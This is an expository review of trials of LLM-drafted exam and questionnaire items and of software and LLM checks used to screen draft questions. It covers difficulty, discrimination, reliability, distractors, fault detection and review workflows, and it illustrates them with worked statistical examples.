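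A trial with younger pupils had less favourable results. Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, had GPT-4o write questions in Polish for TIMSS, a study that compares pupils' mathematics and science across countries. They corrected spelling and obvious errors and removed duplicates, but otherwise left the drafts unchanged. In autumn 2024 they mixed 96 of these questions with 96 real TIMSS questions and gave them to fourth-grade pupils, 1,201 of whom remained in the analysis. Each pupil answered about a quarter of the questions, so each question had roughly 300 answers.

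GPT-4o often wrote questions that were too easy or too hard for ten-year-olds. The researchers counted a question as too easy if its difficulty, b, was below −2 and as too hard if it was above 2. Of the 48 AI mathematics questions, 9 were too easy and 5 too hard. In science, 5 were too easy and 13 too hard, and no pupil got even partial credit on another question, which the researchers had to leave out of their models. Asking for "more challenging" questions did not reliably help, because it produced more very easy questions as well as more hard ones.

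Teachers had selected a third of the AI questions. In science, 3 of the 16 questions they chose fell outside the acceptable range of difficulty, compared with 15 of the 32 they didn't choose. Muszyński and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can judge difficulty, but part of the difference comes from the question format. Fourteen of the 16 chosen science questions were multiple-choice, and only 4 of GPT-4o's 32 multiple-choice science questions were too hard, compared with 9 of its 16 short-answer ones. In mathematics, the teachers' selection did no better than the rest, with 6 of 16 outside the range compared with 8 of 32.

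### Questions that people edited first

An exam body would normally edit a draft before using it. In 2026 Sze, Lim and colleagues compared edited machine drafts with human-written questions in *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote 30 five-option questions for doctors in Singapore who were preparing for a national exam in family medicine. The study team edited every draft for clinical accuracy, consistency with local guidelines, wording and the quality of the distractors. Clinician-educators wrote another 30 questions on the same 30 topics, using the same sample question and guidance. Seventy-three doctors answered all 60 questions without knowing which ones ChatGPT had drafted.

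The doctors averaged 19.1 out of 30 on the AI-drafted questions and 21.1 on the educators' questions. The gap is too consistent across the doctors to be chance, so these 30 AI-drafted questions were harder for them. But questions vary so much in difficulty that another 30 from the same process might not be.

The AI-drafted questions were worse at distinguishing stronger from weaker test takers. The mean correlation between a question and the rest of the test was 0.09 for the AI-drafted questions and 0.18 for the educators' questions. This difference (P = .04) missed the stricter threshold of .025 that the researchers had set because they were making two comparisons. Both correlations are low, partly because the test takers were all qualified doctors studying for the same exam, so their abilities differed little. Reliability was 0.38 for the AI-drafted set and 0.60 for the educators' set.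 Removing one ethics question would have raised the AI-drafted set's reliability to 0.45.

The distractors, or wrong options, may be the reason. In 17 of the 30 AI-drafted questions, at most one of the four distractors was chosen by at least 5 percent of the doctors. The same was true of 13 of the educators' questions, so the difference could be chance. The doctors still rated the two sets as equally clear, equally relevant to their practice and about equally difficult.

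In *Psychometric comparison of AI-assisted and traditional assessment item development*, Ouazzani (2026) also found weaker distractors in AI-assisted questions, using field-test data from Part One of the CIA exam, which certifies internal auditors worldwide. The AI-assisted questions discriminated about as well as the traditional ones but were easier, and they remained easier after Ouazzani allowed for regional differences. The weaker distractors are consistent with the lower difficulty, because a candidate who can rule out two wrong options is more likely to guess the key.

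AQA, an English exam board, has run a trial closer to school exams. According to the e-Assessment Association's *New AQA research examines whether AI can write high-stakes exam questions*, 203 students took a practice paper in biology for the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. The paper mixed AI-written and human-written questions. Teachers judged the questions, and senior assessment experts reviewed their quality. Patrick Coates, the association's chief executive, saw "genuine potential" in the findings but also a continuing need for human expertise and further testing. The association's announcement gives no figures for facility or discrimination, so readers can't tell from it whether the AI questions were as good. The trial's design can still show whether the questions that teachers and senior experts dislike are the ones that perform badly with students.

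Combining these trials into one estimate would be hard to justify. Sze and colleagues note that recent reviews found large differences between studies in the prompts, models and measures of quality. The models' age also matters, since all of them are now several versions old, but a newer model does not guarantee better questions. ChatGPT-5.1 is the most recent model named in these trials, and experts edited its drafts, yet its questions fared worse on discrimination, relative to the comparison questions, than o3-mini's unedited ones. The trials also differed in their subjects, test takers and comparison questions, and any of these differences could matter more than the model.

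### What an average hides

Two sets of questions can have the same average discrimination but differ greatly in practice. In a hypothetical example, an exam body pretests two sets of 50 questions and rejects any question whose correlation with the total score is below 0.10.

| Correlation with total score | Questions in set A | Questions in set B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.00 | 2 | 6 |
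| 0.20 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 24 | 36 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
| **Mean correlation** | **0.24** | **0.24** |
| **Rejected** | **2** | **10** |

If the exam body used both sets without pretesting, set B would do more harm, because stronger candidates would be more likely than weaker ones to lose marks on four of its questions. With pretesting, set B may be the better choice, because the 40 questions that passed have a mean correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.25 for the 48 that passed from set A. A developer therefore needs to know how many questions failed as well as the average correlation, and whether anyone will remove the failed questions before they affect scores.

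In the Polish trial, Muszyński and colleagues found that discrimination followed a very similar distribution in the two sets of questions, apart from the extremes. However, the sets' counts of problem questions look quite different.

| Problem | GPT-4o questions (96) | TIMSS questions (95) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative discrimination | 4 | 0 |
| Low discrimination (a below 0.5, but positive) | 11 | 6 |
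| Too easy | 14 | 4 |
| Too hard | 18 | 1 |
| Poor fit to the IRT model | 11 | 5 |
| DIF between boys and girls | 2 | 2 |
| At least one distractor that hardly anyone chose | 16 | 23 |
| **At least one of these problems** | **55** | **37** |

Averages are even less informative about difficulty, because questions that are too easy cancel out questions that are too hard. A third of GPT-4o's questions were outside the acceptable range, but because 14 were on one side and 18 on the other, their mean could still have looked reasonable. Distractors are the exception in this table. Even the real TIMSS questions often had a distractor that almost nobody chose, so this fault is common in human writing too.

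The American college study can't provide a similar count, for two reasons. First, Isley and colleagues assumed that the logarithm of a question's discrimination, a, follows a normal distribution. Only positive numbers have logarithms, so every question in their analysis has positive discrimination, including any with a wrong key. Second, their method pulls each question's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the question has few answers. The AI exams had about 17 students per class, whereas each AP question had roughly 200 answers (478 × 10 / 24). Isley and colleagues report that none of the AI questions had low discrimination, compared with 8 percent of the AP questions, and that the AI questions were more alike. The method would tend to produce that pattern even if the AI questions varied as much as the AP questions.

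Conversely, a simple correlation from a small sample can make sound questions look faulty. Six of the 30 AI-drafted questions in the Singapore trial had negative discrimination, compared with three of the educators'. With 73 test takers, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√72, or 0.12. If every AI-drafted question had a true correlation of 0.09, about 22 percent of them, or six or seven in 30, would come out negative by chance. For the educators' questions, with a true correlation of 0.18, the number would be about two. The observed counts are therefore close to what we would expect from the averages alone. The trial is some evidence that the AI-drafted set was weaker as a whole, but it can't show which of the six questions were faulty.

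### What the questions were up against

TIMSS questions reach pupils only after expert review and field trials, and Muszyński and colleagues call them "the world's aristocracy of items". The 96 questions from GPT-4o were close to first drafts. Of these, 55 had a problem, compared with 37 of the TIMSS questions, which shows how far the drafts were from a finished product. The comparison doesn't show whether human first drafts would have done better, because nobody tested the questions that TIMSS developers wrote and later threw away.

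The Singapore trial is fairer in this respect because neither set of questions had been pretested. Only four of the educators' questions discriminated well, and half were too easy by the researchers' standard, compared with a third of the AI-drafted ones. An exam body that compares AI drafts with idealised human-written questions will overestimate how much quality it would lose by using the drafts.

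A team of eight clinicians edited the Singapore questions, so the results reflect the team's skill as well as the model's. A strong team could fix poor drafts that a hurried one might approve. Because the doctors taking the test never saw the unedited versions, the trial can't show how much the editing improved the questions or whether it introduced any of the problems. A trial comparing raw drafts, edited drafts and human-written questions edited in the same way would separate the model's contribution from the editors'.

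The college study has a different weakness. It can't separate the effect of a question's subject from the effect of its author, because all the AP questions were about statistics, while the AI questions covered programming, chemistry and other subjects, and went to different students. The shared test at the start of the semester corrects for differences in quantitative ability, but not for differences in how hard students had studied for a course such as chemistry. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that assigning the AI and human exams at random would be better.

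### Whether the questions measure the right thing

A question can have good statistics and still measure something other than the intended construct. AIR's pilot illustrates this, although its items were personality statements, which have no correct answers and therefore no facility. Belwalkar, Curnow and Campbell (2025), in *Comparison of AI and Human-Generated Item Performance*, gave 686 people a mixture of 135 statements by ChatGPT-4 and 126 published ones by human writers. The statements, such as "I take charge when the situation needs a solution", covered learning agility, proactivity and self-regulation.

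The statements that the team kept for its final scales worked well together. The human scales had reliabilities of 0.88, 0.92 and 0.89, and the corresponding AI scales had 0.83, 0.87 and 0.92. In each pair the more reliable scale was also the longer one, and length by itself raises reliability. The standard correction for this, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives the reliability of a scale that is k times as long as one with reliability r:

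new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The first AI scale had 7 statements and the human one had 9. Correcting for this difference in length (k = 9/7) raises the AI scale's reliability from 0.83 to about 0.86. After the same correction, the reliability gap between the AI and human scales is only about 0.02 in each of the three pairs.

Reading the statements revealed differences between the two sets that those figures did not show. Four researchers read ChatGPT's original statements and judged that about 20 percent had nothing to do with the trait in question. For each trait, the AI and human statements shared at least one theme, but most themes appeared in only one set. Two scales with the same name and nearly the same reliability were therefore measuring partly different things.

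For knowledge tests, researchers can check whether people who do well on AI-written questions also do well on human-written ones. Muszyński and colleagues estimated that ability on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science, after correcting for measurement error. They conclude that both sets measure essentially the same thing, and suggest a few bad AI-written questions explain the remaining difference.

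In Singapore the doctors' two scores correlated at only 0.49, and Sze and colleagues conclude that the two sets are not interchangeable for judging an individual. That is right for such short tests, but it isn't evidence that the AI questions measured something else. Two unreliable scores can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same ability. Dividing by the square root of the product of the reliabilities corrects for this:

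0.49 / √(0.38 × 0.60) ≈ 1.03.

A true correlation can't exceed 1, and the estimate is very rough because it comes from only 73 people. Still, it suggests that noise accounts for most or all of the disagreement.

Even a correlation near 1 would leave room for doubt, because people who are good at one academic task tend to be good at related ones. A law exam that replaced all its reasoning questions with recall questions might rank candidates in much the same order, but it would no longer show that those who pass can reason about a case, which is part of what a licence is supposed to certify. Candidates would also soon notice the change and shift their studying toward recall.

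Repetition can also narrow what a test measures. The Polish team told GPT-4o which part of the TIMSS framework each question should cover, in the same proportions as the real test, yet about 10 percent of the drafts were close duplicates. Some near-repeats remained in the trial, where two mathematics questions asked for the area of a rectangle with sides of 8 cm and 5 cm, and three science questions were about electrical conductivity. Pupils who got one of these questions right were more likely to get a similar one right than their ability would predict. Such a pair counts as two questions on the blueprint but gives less information than two independent ones, and it makes the test look more reliable than it is. Statistical checks found four such pairs in the trial, all made up of GPT-4o questions.

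### Volunteers and real candidates

The results also depend on how hard people try. The doctors in Singapore were unpaid volunteers who responded to emails and WhatsApp messages. Instructors in the college study could set the exam as homework, where students could look things up or ask a chatbot. In Poland, the researchers removed 196 of 1,397 test records, including those of 58 pupils who finished suspiciously fast and 54 who left the test window. Some records had more than one problem. Careless answers make every question look less discriminating. Looking answers up makes questions seem easier, possibly some types more than others.

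Trials with volunteers can't show how well questions work once test takers prepare for them. Coaching companies have reason to look for giveaways like the piano in the hernia template, but a volunteer taking a single research test does not. Even perfect results in a trial are therefore little evidence of how AI questions will perform in their second or third year of use.

Field-test data like Ouazzani's, from a working certification exam, come closer to real conditions. The California bar exam went further in February 2025 by using AI-drafted questions that counted towards real results.

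### Time and cost

These trials hardly measured whether machine drafting saves effort, which is the main argument for it. Isley and colleagues write that AI could produce questions of similar discriminating power "at a fraction of the cost", but they don't report what either kind of question cost. Sze and colleagues' outcomes covered how the questions performed and what the doctors thought of them, but not editing time. Belwalkar and colleagues give no times either. Duolingo came closest by recording how long its reviewers took, but it doesn't compare those times with how long its staff would have needed to write the same tasks from scratch.

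AI may save less effort than expected on some parts of the work. Many TIMSS questions need a picture, and the Polish team found making these with AI laborious. The image generator, DALL-E 3, tended to change details such as the number of objects, so the team had GPT-4 write drawing code for precise diagrams. Someone had to choose a method for each picture and keep correcting the results. The team still thought the work would have been far more laborious without the tools.

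The cost of a draft matters less than the cost of a question that helps measure candidates reliably. Sze and colleagues estimate that a test would need 116 AI-drafted questions like theirs, or 48 of the educators', to reach a reliability of 0.70. AI-drafted questions would therefore save money only if each cost less than about 41 percent (48/116) as much as an educator's question, and candidates would sit an exam more than twice as long. The estimate is imprecise because the reliability of the AI-drafted set could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.56. An exam body would also discard the worst questions before using the rest, which would narrow the gap.

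Pretest capacity limits the savings further. In 2015, NCBE could pretest 100 bar exam questions at one sitting. At the failure rate of the invented set A, 96 of them would pass, and at set B's rate, 80 would. Drafting ten times as many questions would not change either number. An exam body with such a limit gains more from finding bad drafts before pretesting than from producing more drafts.

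## Checking draft questions by machine

Pretest slots are scarce, so developers use software to check draft questions for faults before candidates, and often before experts, see the drafts. Some checks are simple rules, such as a search for "none of the above". In others, an LLM answers the question, compares it with the content outline or other questions, or critiques it.

### What a check catches and misses

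The sensitivity of a check is the share of flawed items it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound items it passes. Suppose a developer has 1,000 drafts, 200 of them seriously flawed, and uses a check with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Passed | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| **Total** | **200** | **800** | **1,000** |

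If the exam body fills 100 pretest slots at random from the drafts that passed, about 5 will go to flawed drafts, compared with 20 without the check. But a third of the flagged drafts are sound, and experts still need to read the drafts that passed because 40 of them are seriously flawed.

The same check is much less useful when faults are rare. Srisomsak, Sitticharoon and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education*, analysed 14,238 exam questions from a Thai medical school. Staff corrected the scoring of only 81 (0.6 percent) after students had taken the exams. Nearly half of the 81 had more than one right answer, and another 41 percent had the wrong key. On 1,000 questions like these, the check in the table would flag about 104, and about 5 of those would be faulty.

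A developer can catch more faults by adding a second check and flagging any draft that fails either one. If the second check is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently, only 8 of the 200 flawed drafts get through (200 × 0.2 × 0.2), but the number of sound drafts flagged rises from 80 to 152. In practice, two checks often miss the same faults, especially if they use the same LLM. In Isley and colleagues' college exams, one model wrote the questions, judged them and checked the answers.

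### Rules for known writing faults

Test developers have long kept lists of writing faults that confuse candidates or give the answer away. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews 14 studies of automated checks, many based on a list of 19 such faults. One program, SAQUET, checks for all 19. It uses text searches for visible patterns, language-processing software for relations between words, and an LLM to confirm some of the harder cases. Moore co-wrote five of the 14 studies, including the one that introduced SAQUET.

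The usual measure of success is F1, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are correct) and runs from 0 to 1. On 271 questions from five subjects, SAQUET's F1 varied greatly by type of fault.

| Fault | Questions with the fault | F1, lowest to highest subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the middle of the question | 6 | 1.00 |
| "None of the above" | 13 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Key stands out as the longest option | 59 | 0.60–1.00 |
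| Ambiguous wording | 40 | 0.00–0.58 |
| More than one correct answer | 12 | 0.00–0.46 |

SAQUET was therefore weakest on the fault that most often forced the Thai school to correct its scoring.

Accuracy can be misleading here because faults are rare. SAQUET agreed with human reviewers on 94 percent of 5,149 decisions (271 questions × 19 faults), but the reviewers found only 356 faults, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored 93 percent. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 LLMs on the same 19 faults, using a separate prompt for each fault with a definition and six examples. On exam questions written by educators, the most accurate LLM, Gemma-3 27B, also scored 93 percent but found almost none of the faults (F1 of 0.03). The best F1 for an LLM was 0.39, compared with 0.52 for SAQUET, whose developers had tuned it on those questions. The LLMs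 all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Some flagged items break a rule for good reason. Words such as "always" often give away a wrong option, but a mathematical statement may need them. An item can also follow every rule and still be wrong. If someone marked the wrong option as correct in the removal item (the question about moving a lawsuit to federal court), its wording would still follow the rules.

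LLMs can also try to fix the faults they flag. In one trial that Moore and Diana describe, GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions, after which 17 had no writing faults but only 14 still tested the intended content. In another, LLMs rewrote questions from a set used to test AI systems. The share with at least two faults fell from 97 percent to between 64 and 68 percent, but the checking software found new faults in more than half of the revised questions. Revised questions therefore need a full review, including a check that they still test what the blueprint requires.

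### Answering the question to test its key

The most direct way to test a key is to have an LLM answer the question without being told which option is marked correct. If the model picks another option, the key may be wrong, a distractor may also be correct, or the model may have made a mistake. Using several models makes a model mistake a less likely explanation.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of LLMs on statistics exams, checked 73 multiple-choice questions this way before using them. It checked every question that no more than one model had answered correctly against the original exam materials. Two answer keys, both from a high-school exam, were wrong. One of them listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The remaining flagged questions were hard, or depended on a picture or an earlier question that the models had not seen.

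The method can miss most faults, however. Moore and Diana review a study of clinical pharmacology questions in which the check flagged a question if two models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The reported rates correspond to flagging 6 of 17 faulty questions and 5 of 70 sound ones. When a question has two defensible answers, the models may pick the one that the author had in mind. They can also share the author's mistake. If a court changed the home-state rule last month, a model trained on older text would confirm the outdated key.

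A looser rule catches more problems but can flag too many questions to be useful. Lombardi, Destere and colleagues (2026), in *Ambiguity Detection in Medical Exams via Large Language Models*, had four LLMs answer 264 questions from French emergency and intensive care exams. They labelled a question ambiguous if at least two models gave different wrong answers. Nearly two-thirds were labelled ambiguous, which gives a reviewer little idea of where to look first. This kind of check should improve as LLMs make fewer mistakes, because disagreement with the key will then more often mean that the key is wrong.

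A related check hides the question and shows the model only the options. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, and a test taker might pick the soda can just because it is the only drink. Their software flags an item if at least two of three LLMs pick the correct answer from the options alone and the models cannot work out what the question was. The second condition matters because a model that infers the question (here, which of these can be recycled) is using relevant knowledge. With GPT-5, this check matched human judgements 82 percent of the time on questions from AI test sets, compared with 64 percent for never flagging anything.

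### Matching items to the content outline

Even a sound question causes a problem if it is filed under the wrong topic, because the exam will then cover too little of that topic. In *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers (2025) paired each of 3,011 mathematics and reading questions for American children from kindergarten to fifth grade with the correct skill and three wrong ones: one from another subject, one from another area of the same subject, and one from the same area. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each pair matched.

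The model easily recognised that a fractions question did not match a reading skill. It had much more trouble when the question was paired with a neighbouring skill, spotting as few as 45 percent of the mismatches in one mathematics grade and 49 percent in one reading grade. The first prompt had told the model not to call a pair misaligned without clear evidence. When the researchers reversed that instruction, the lowest figures rose to 54 and 71 percent, but the model also rejected more correct pairs. A small change in a prompt can therefore change how strictly the model judges questions.

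For third-grade reading, the model chose the right skill from the full list of 33 only 39 percent of the time, but the right skill was among its top five 78 percent of the time. An expert sorting an old question bank under a new outline could save time by starting from those five suggestions.

An exam body with a large, already sorted question bank can train its own model instead. Fu, Jiao and colleagues did this in *Text-Based Approaches to Item Alignment to Content Standards* (2025) for a college admissions test of reading and writing that covers 10 skills in 4 areas. Including more of each item's text improved the results more than adding training items did.

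### Duplicates and items that give each other away

A thousand draft questions form 499,500 pairs, far too many for people to compare. Software that counts shared words finds near-copies quickly but misses paraphrases. Developers also use embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026), in *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, had an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4, compare items directly. It scored every pair from 0 to 30 for structure (format, sentence pattern and wording) and again for meaning (theme, content and tone). They combined the scores as

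similarity = 0.3 × structure + 0.7 × meaning.

One questionnaire about relationships includes a statement about being nervous when partners get too close and another about being frustrated when a partner is not around enough. The pair scored 16 for structure but only 6 for meaning, for a total of 9.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on all 36 statements in the questionnaire, using answers from 35,278 people. As in the Polish trial, the sign of repetition was agreement between answers to two statements beyond what the trait being measured explains. This extra agreement had a correlation of 0.50 with the LLM's similarity scores and close to zero with two measures based on shared words. The result may overstate how well the LLM detects repetition, because the questionnaire measures two traits, anxiety and avoidance, and the researchers appear to have modelled only one. Some of the extra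 agreement could come from the second trait. They also did not test the method on exam questions, where two items can share a story but test different rules.

One item can also give away the answer to another. Suppose another question on the bar exam began, "Because the retailer was sued in its home state, it could not move the case to federal court." That sentence answers the removal item, even if the second question is about something else. A similarity check might flag the pair, but it would also flag many harmless pairs on the same topic. A more direct check would have an LLM judge whether reading one question helps to answer the other. This takes two comparisons for each pair, or 39,800 for a 200-question exam, so it is more practical for an assembled exam than for a whole bank.

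### Predicting whether an item will be accepted

Each of these checks looks for one kind of fault. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, instead trained a model to predict the final decision on an item, whatever the reason for it. They used 52,759 English and mathematics items written for state tests in grades 3 to 11. Maeda works for Smarter Balanced, which develops tests for American states.

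Items counted as accepted if they had passed expert review and field testing (pretesting) and were suitable for live exams. They counted as rejected if the programme had permanently withdrawn them at any stage, including after live use. Maeda and Lu left out items still awaiting field testing. Of the rest, 34 percent were rejected (30 percent in English and 39 percent in mathematics).

The model received the question and any answer options, but not the reading passages, pictures, tables, scoring guides or answer keys, so it could not detect a wrong key. Maeda and Lu used about 80 percent of the items for training, 10 percent for tuning and 10 percent for the final test. They kept items about the same passage in the same group, so that training on one item could not improve the model's results on a related item in the test.

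The method first uses Qwen3-0.6B, a very small LLM, to read the item, its grade and the curriculum standard it is meant to test, and write about two sentences of criticism or praise. Two copies of another language model, DeBERTa, then process the text, one trained on the items and the other on the critiques. Finally, a small network combines their outputs into a probability of rejection, and the system flags the item if that probability is at least 0.5.

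Maeda and Lu compared the combined model with simpler versions. The table below reports each model's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen rejected item a higher probability of rejection than a randomly chosen accepted one. An AUC of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 decides directly, without training | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
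| Item text only | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Critique only | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Text and critique | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Text and critique, mathematics | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Text and critique, English | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.83 |

Accepting every item would have been right about 66 percent of the time overall, 61 percent in mathematics and 70 percent in English. The model therefore does much better than this in mathematics but only slightly better in English. Maeda and Lu suggest that many English items failed because of their passages, which the model never saw. Training separate models for the two subjects made little difference.

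Maeda and Lu also tried flagging every item with a rejection probability of at least 0.25. Sensitivity rose to 0.90, but specificity fell to 0.42. Out of 1,000 such items, the system would flag 306 of the 340 that the programme rejected, along with 383 that it accepted. The remaining 311 would pass, including 34 that the programme rejected. Maeda and Lu argue that this threshold can make sense when an LLM writes the drafts, because discarded drafts are easy to replace. They did not test separately whether the model works as well on LLM drafts, which may have different faults.

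Only 19 percent of the rejected test items had a usable record of why the programme had withdrawn them. Among those, the model caught 66 percent of the items with poor statistics but only 27 percent of those with problems of bias, sensitivity or accessibility, nearly all of which were in English. The model's predictions had a correlation of −0.30 with facility, so it tended to flag hard items. Their correlation with discrimination was only about −0.06, so the model was little help in finding items that discriminate poorly.

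The critiques improved the predictions but were poor advice for reviewers. One described a phrase as ambiguous but concluded that the item met the criteria for clarity. Another reported no ambiguity, bias or mismatch in a third-grade item that the programme had accepted, yet adding that critique raised the predicted chance of rejection from 33 to 77 percent. DeBERTa evidently used patterns in the critiques other than their stated verdicts, so a reviewer could not treat critiques like these as reasons for the prediction. Maeda and Lu suggest that a larger LLM might write better ones.

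### Agreement with reviewers is not accuracy

Maeda and Lu's model learned to predict what one testing programme did with its items, which did not always reflect their quality. The model flagged 75 percent of "abandoned" items, for which the programme had found no suitable place in an exam, but a smaller share of items with poor statistics. Some of the abandoned items had nothing wrong with them.

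A checker trained on past decisions also learns the committee's mistakes. Suppose that in the example of 1,000 drafts, the committee labelled 30 of the 200 flawed ones as sound. A checker that reproduced every decision would score 100 percent for accuracy while passing all 30. A better checker that also caught those 30 would appear to have made 30 false alarms and would score 97 percent, so a developer who chose between the two on these scores would pick the worse one.

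Reviewers also disagree with one another. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, Aydin, Coşkun and Hamal (2026) had three medical education experts rate 85 exam questions, including on how well each tested its intended learning outcome. On that criterion, all three gave the same rating for only one question, and no two agreed for 49 questions. The researchers judged three LLMs against the majority rating, or the lowest rating if there was no majority. This standard is partly arbitrary, so a model can't agree closely with it.

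The experts judged, by majority, that 50 of the 85 questions had at least one technical fault. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 43 of those 50, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 44. Each model also flagged 12 of the 35 questions that the experts considered sound. A model and the experts can also report similar totals but flag different questions. For example, Gemini and the experts each found 14 questions in which the correct answer stood out, but the reported level of agreement implies that they had only three of those questions in common.

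Developers can get better labels from evidence that the committee did not have. Corrections made after an exam, like the Thai school's, reveal faults that reviewers missed, but only those that someone noticed. Candidates' answers also help, although 11 of 77 corrected questions in Srisomsak and colleagues' data had passed the school's statistical thresholds. Developers can also plant faults in sound questions and count how many the checker finds. Moore and Diana warn that developers can't tell from planted faults alone how many sound questions the checker would flag in an ordinary question bank.

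### How filters shape what experts see

When software screens drafts before experts read them, its settings influence the exam even if experts make every later decision. Brooks (*What Reaches Expert Review?*, 2026) measured this influence using 32,000 LLM-written statements for personality questionnaires. Two LLMs, each given two sets of instructions, produced four pools of 8,000 statements, covering 20 attributes such as curiosity and humility.

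Brooks converted each pool of statements into numbers with five embedding models. Software then removed redundant statements and applied two filters that each kept statements whose place in a network of similar statements was stable. It then shortlisted 40 of the remaining statements, two for each attribute, based on how closely each statement matched the attribute's description.

Each choice in the process changed the shortlist. Two shortlists drawn from the same pool with different embedding models typically shared only 6 of their 40 statements. Keeping only statements that passed both filters, instead of either one, removed 35 percent of the eligible statements, and the resulting shortlists typically shared 29 of 40. Statements written by the LLM Qwen gave more consistent results across embedding models than those written by Gemma, another LLM.

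Every complete shortlist covered all 20 attributes, so a manager who checked only coverage would not have noticed any of this. Some attributes disappeared earlier in the process. Each batch started with 80 statements, 20 for each of four attributes. With one embedding model and the stricter filter, the software removed every statement for an attribute in 119 of 1,596 cases, and with another embedding model it did so in 27 of 1,600.

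These figures don't apply directly to exams. Personality statements have no correct answers and make no factual claims. Nobody answered Brooks's statements, so the study can't show whether any shortlist was better than another. If the pool contained many equally good statements, swapping one for another would do no harm. The selection was also very strict, at 40 out of 8,000. Small differences in ranking matter much less to an exam body that keeps 760 drafts out of 1,000.

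Some exam developers do select that severely, though. Duolingo sent its reviewers 900 of nearly 125,000 listening conversations. In an exam, a filter that favoured typical wording could remove unusual but valuable questions before reviewers saw them. An exam body can check for this by comparing the drafts before and after each filter, topic by topic, and by having experts read some of the rejected drafts.

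### Ordering the queue, advising a reviewer or rejecting alone

A program can apply 19 rules to 1,000 drafts, a total of 19,000 judgements, and check the last draft in the same way as the first. Committee members get tired, skip rules and interpret them differently. The experts in Aydin and colleagues' study agreed fairly well on whether a question was negatively worded but poorly on several other faults from the same written guide. Experts have little reason to look for faults that a text search can identify, such as "none of the above".

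Consistency is a weaker argument for using LLMs than for using fixed rules, because an LLM may give different answers to the same prompt. Aydin and colleagues ran each prompt three times and used the most common result. Consistency is also a drawback when the rule or model is wrong, because the same mistake affects every item of that kind. Two reviewers with different backgrounds are more likely to catch each other's mistakes.

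How accurate a check needs to be depends on what the exam body does with the result. The least risky use is to rank drafts so that experts read the most promising ones first. A poor ranking only wastes time if the experts eventually read every draft, but if they stop when they have enough questions, the drafts at the bottom are in effect rejected.

A check can also advise reviewers by pointing to possible faults. It should raise few false alarms, because each one takes time to investigate. Its advice should be specific enough for an expert to test, such as "Option C may also be correct because the defendant is a citizen of State B" rather than "72 percent chance of rejection." Reviewers may still accept bad advice, or read an item less carefully when the software has found no fault.

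If the software rejects drafts without human review, the exam body loses the 80 sound drafts in the first example. That may be acceptable when drafts are easy to replace and the losses are spread evenly across topics, but it is much harder to justify for drafts that experts spent hours writing. Letting the software approve drafts without human review is more dangerous, since 40 of the 760 that passed are seriously flawed.

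Moore and Diana recommend that experts also review items the software has not flagged, to estimate how many faults it misses. In the example, a random sample of 100 passed drafts would contain about five flawed ones, and a sample of 50 rejected drafts would contain about 17 sound ones. The exam body would need to repeat the sampling whenever it changed the drafting model, the checker or the type of question, because any of these could change the error rates.

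## Predicting difficulty before or instead of pretesting

Checks like these help an exam body decide which drafts to pretest. If software could also predict how hard each question will be, the exam body might need fewer answers from real test-takers in pretesting, or none.

On the MBE, one question in eight is there only to collect data. Many questions take up a slot and are then rejected. The programme that Maeda and Lu studied had field-tested 86 percent of the items in their data and eventually rejected nearly a quarter of those. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, add that pretesting takes time and can expose unreleased questions. Two of the three work for the body that certifies physician assistants in the United States, and some of their data came from its exam, the PANCE.

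### Predicting difficulty from the question

The older method needs a bank of questions whose difficulty is already known. The developer describes each question in numbers, such as its length, its number of options and how common its words are. The developer then trains a statistical model on most of the bank to predict difficulty from these numbers, and tests it on the rest. One measure of success is the rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of difficulty with the real one. Another is the root-mean-square error, which gives the typical size of the prediction errors and is called the typical error below.

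Some of what makes a reading question hard can be seen in the text. Drum and colleagues used such features to predict facility in reading tests in 1981, according to *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026). In *Examining the Impact of Linguistic Features of Item Options on Response Patterns*, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 502 Cambridge English questions and found that test takers chose a distractor more often if it shared more words with the passage.

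The difficulty of medical questions has been much harder to predict. Xiong and colleagues recount that in 2019 the predictions of a model trained on 12,038 questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE) had a correlation of only 0.32 with real difficulty. In a 2024 competition, 17 teams tried to predict the difficulty of 201 retired USMLE questions. The winner's typical error was 0.299 on the organisers' scale, compared with 0.311 for predicting the average for every question. One likely reason is that the questions are edited to remove padding, misleading details and clues to the correct answer, as the rules for writing them require, which leaves few surface differences for software to use.

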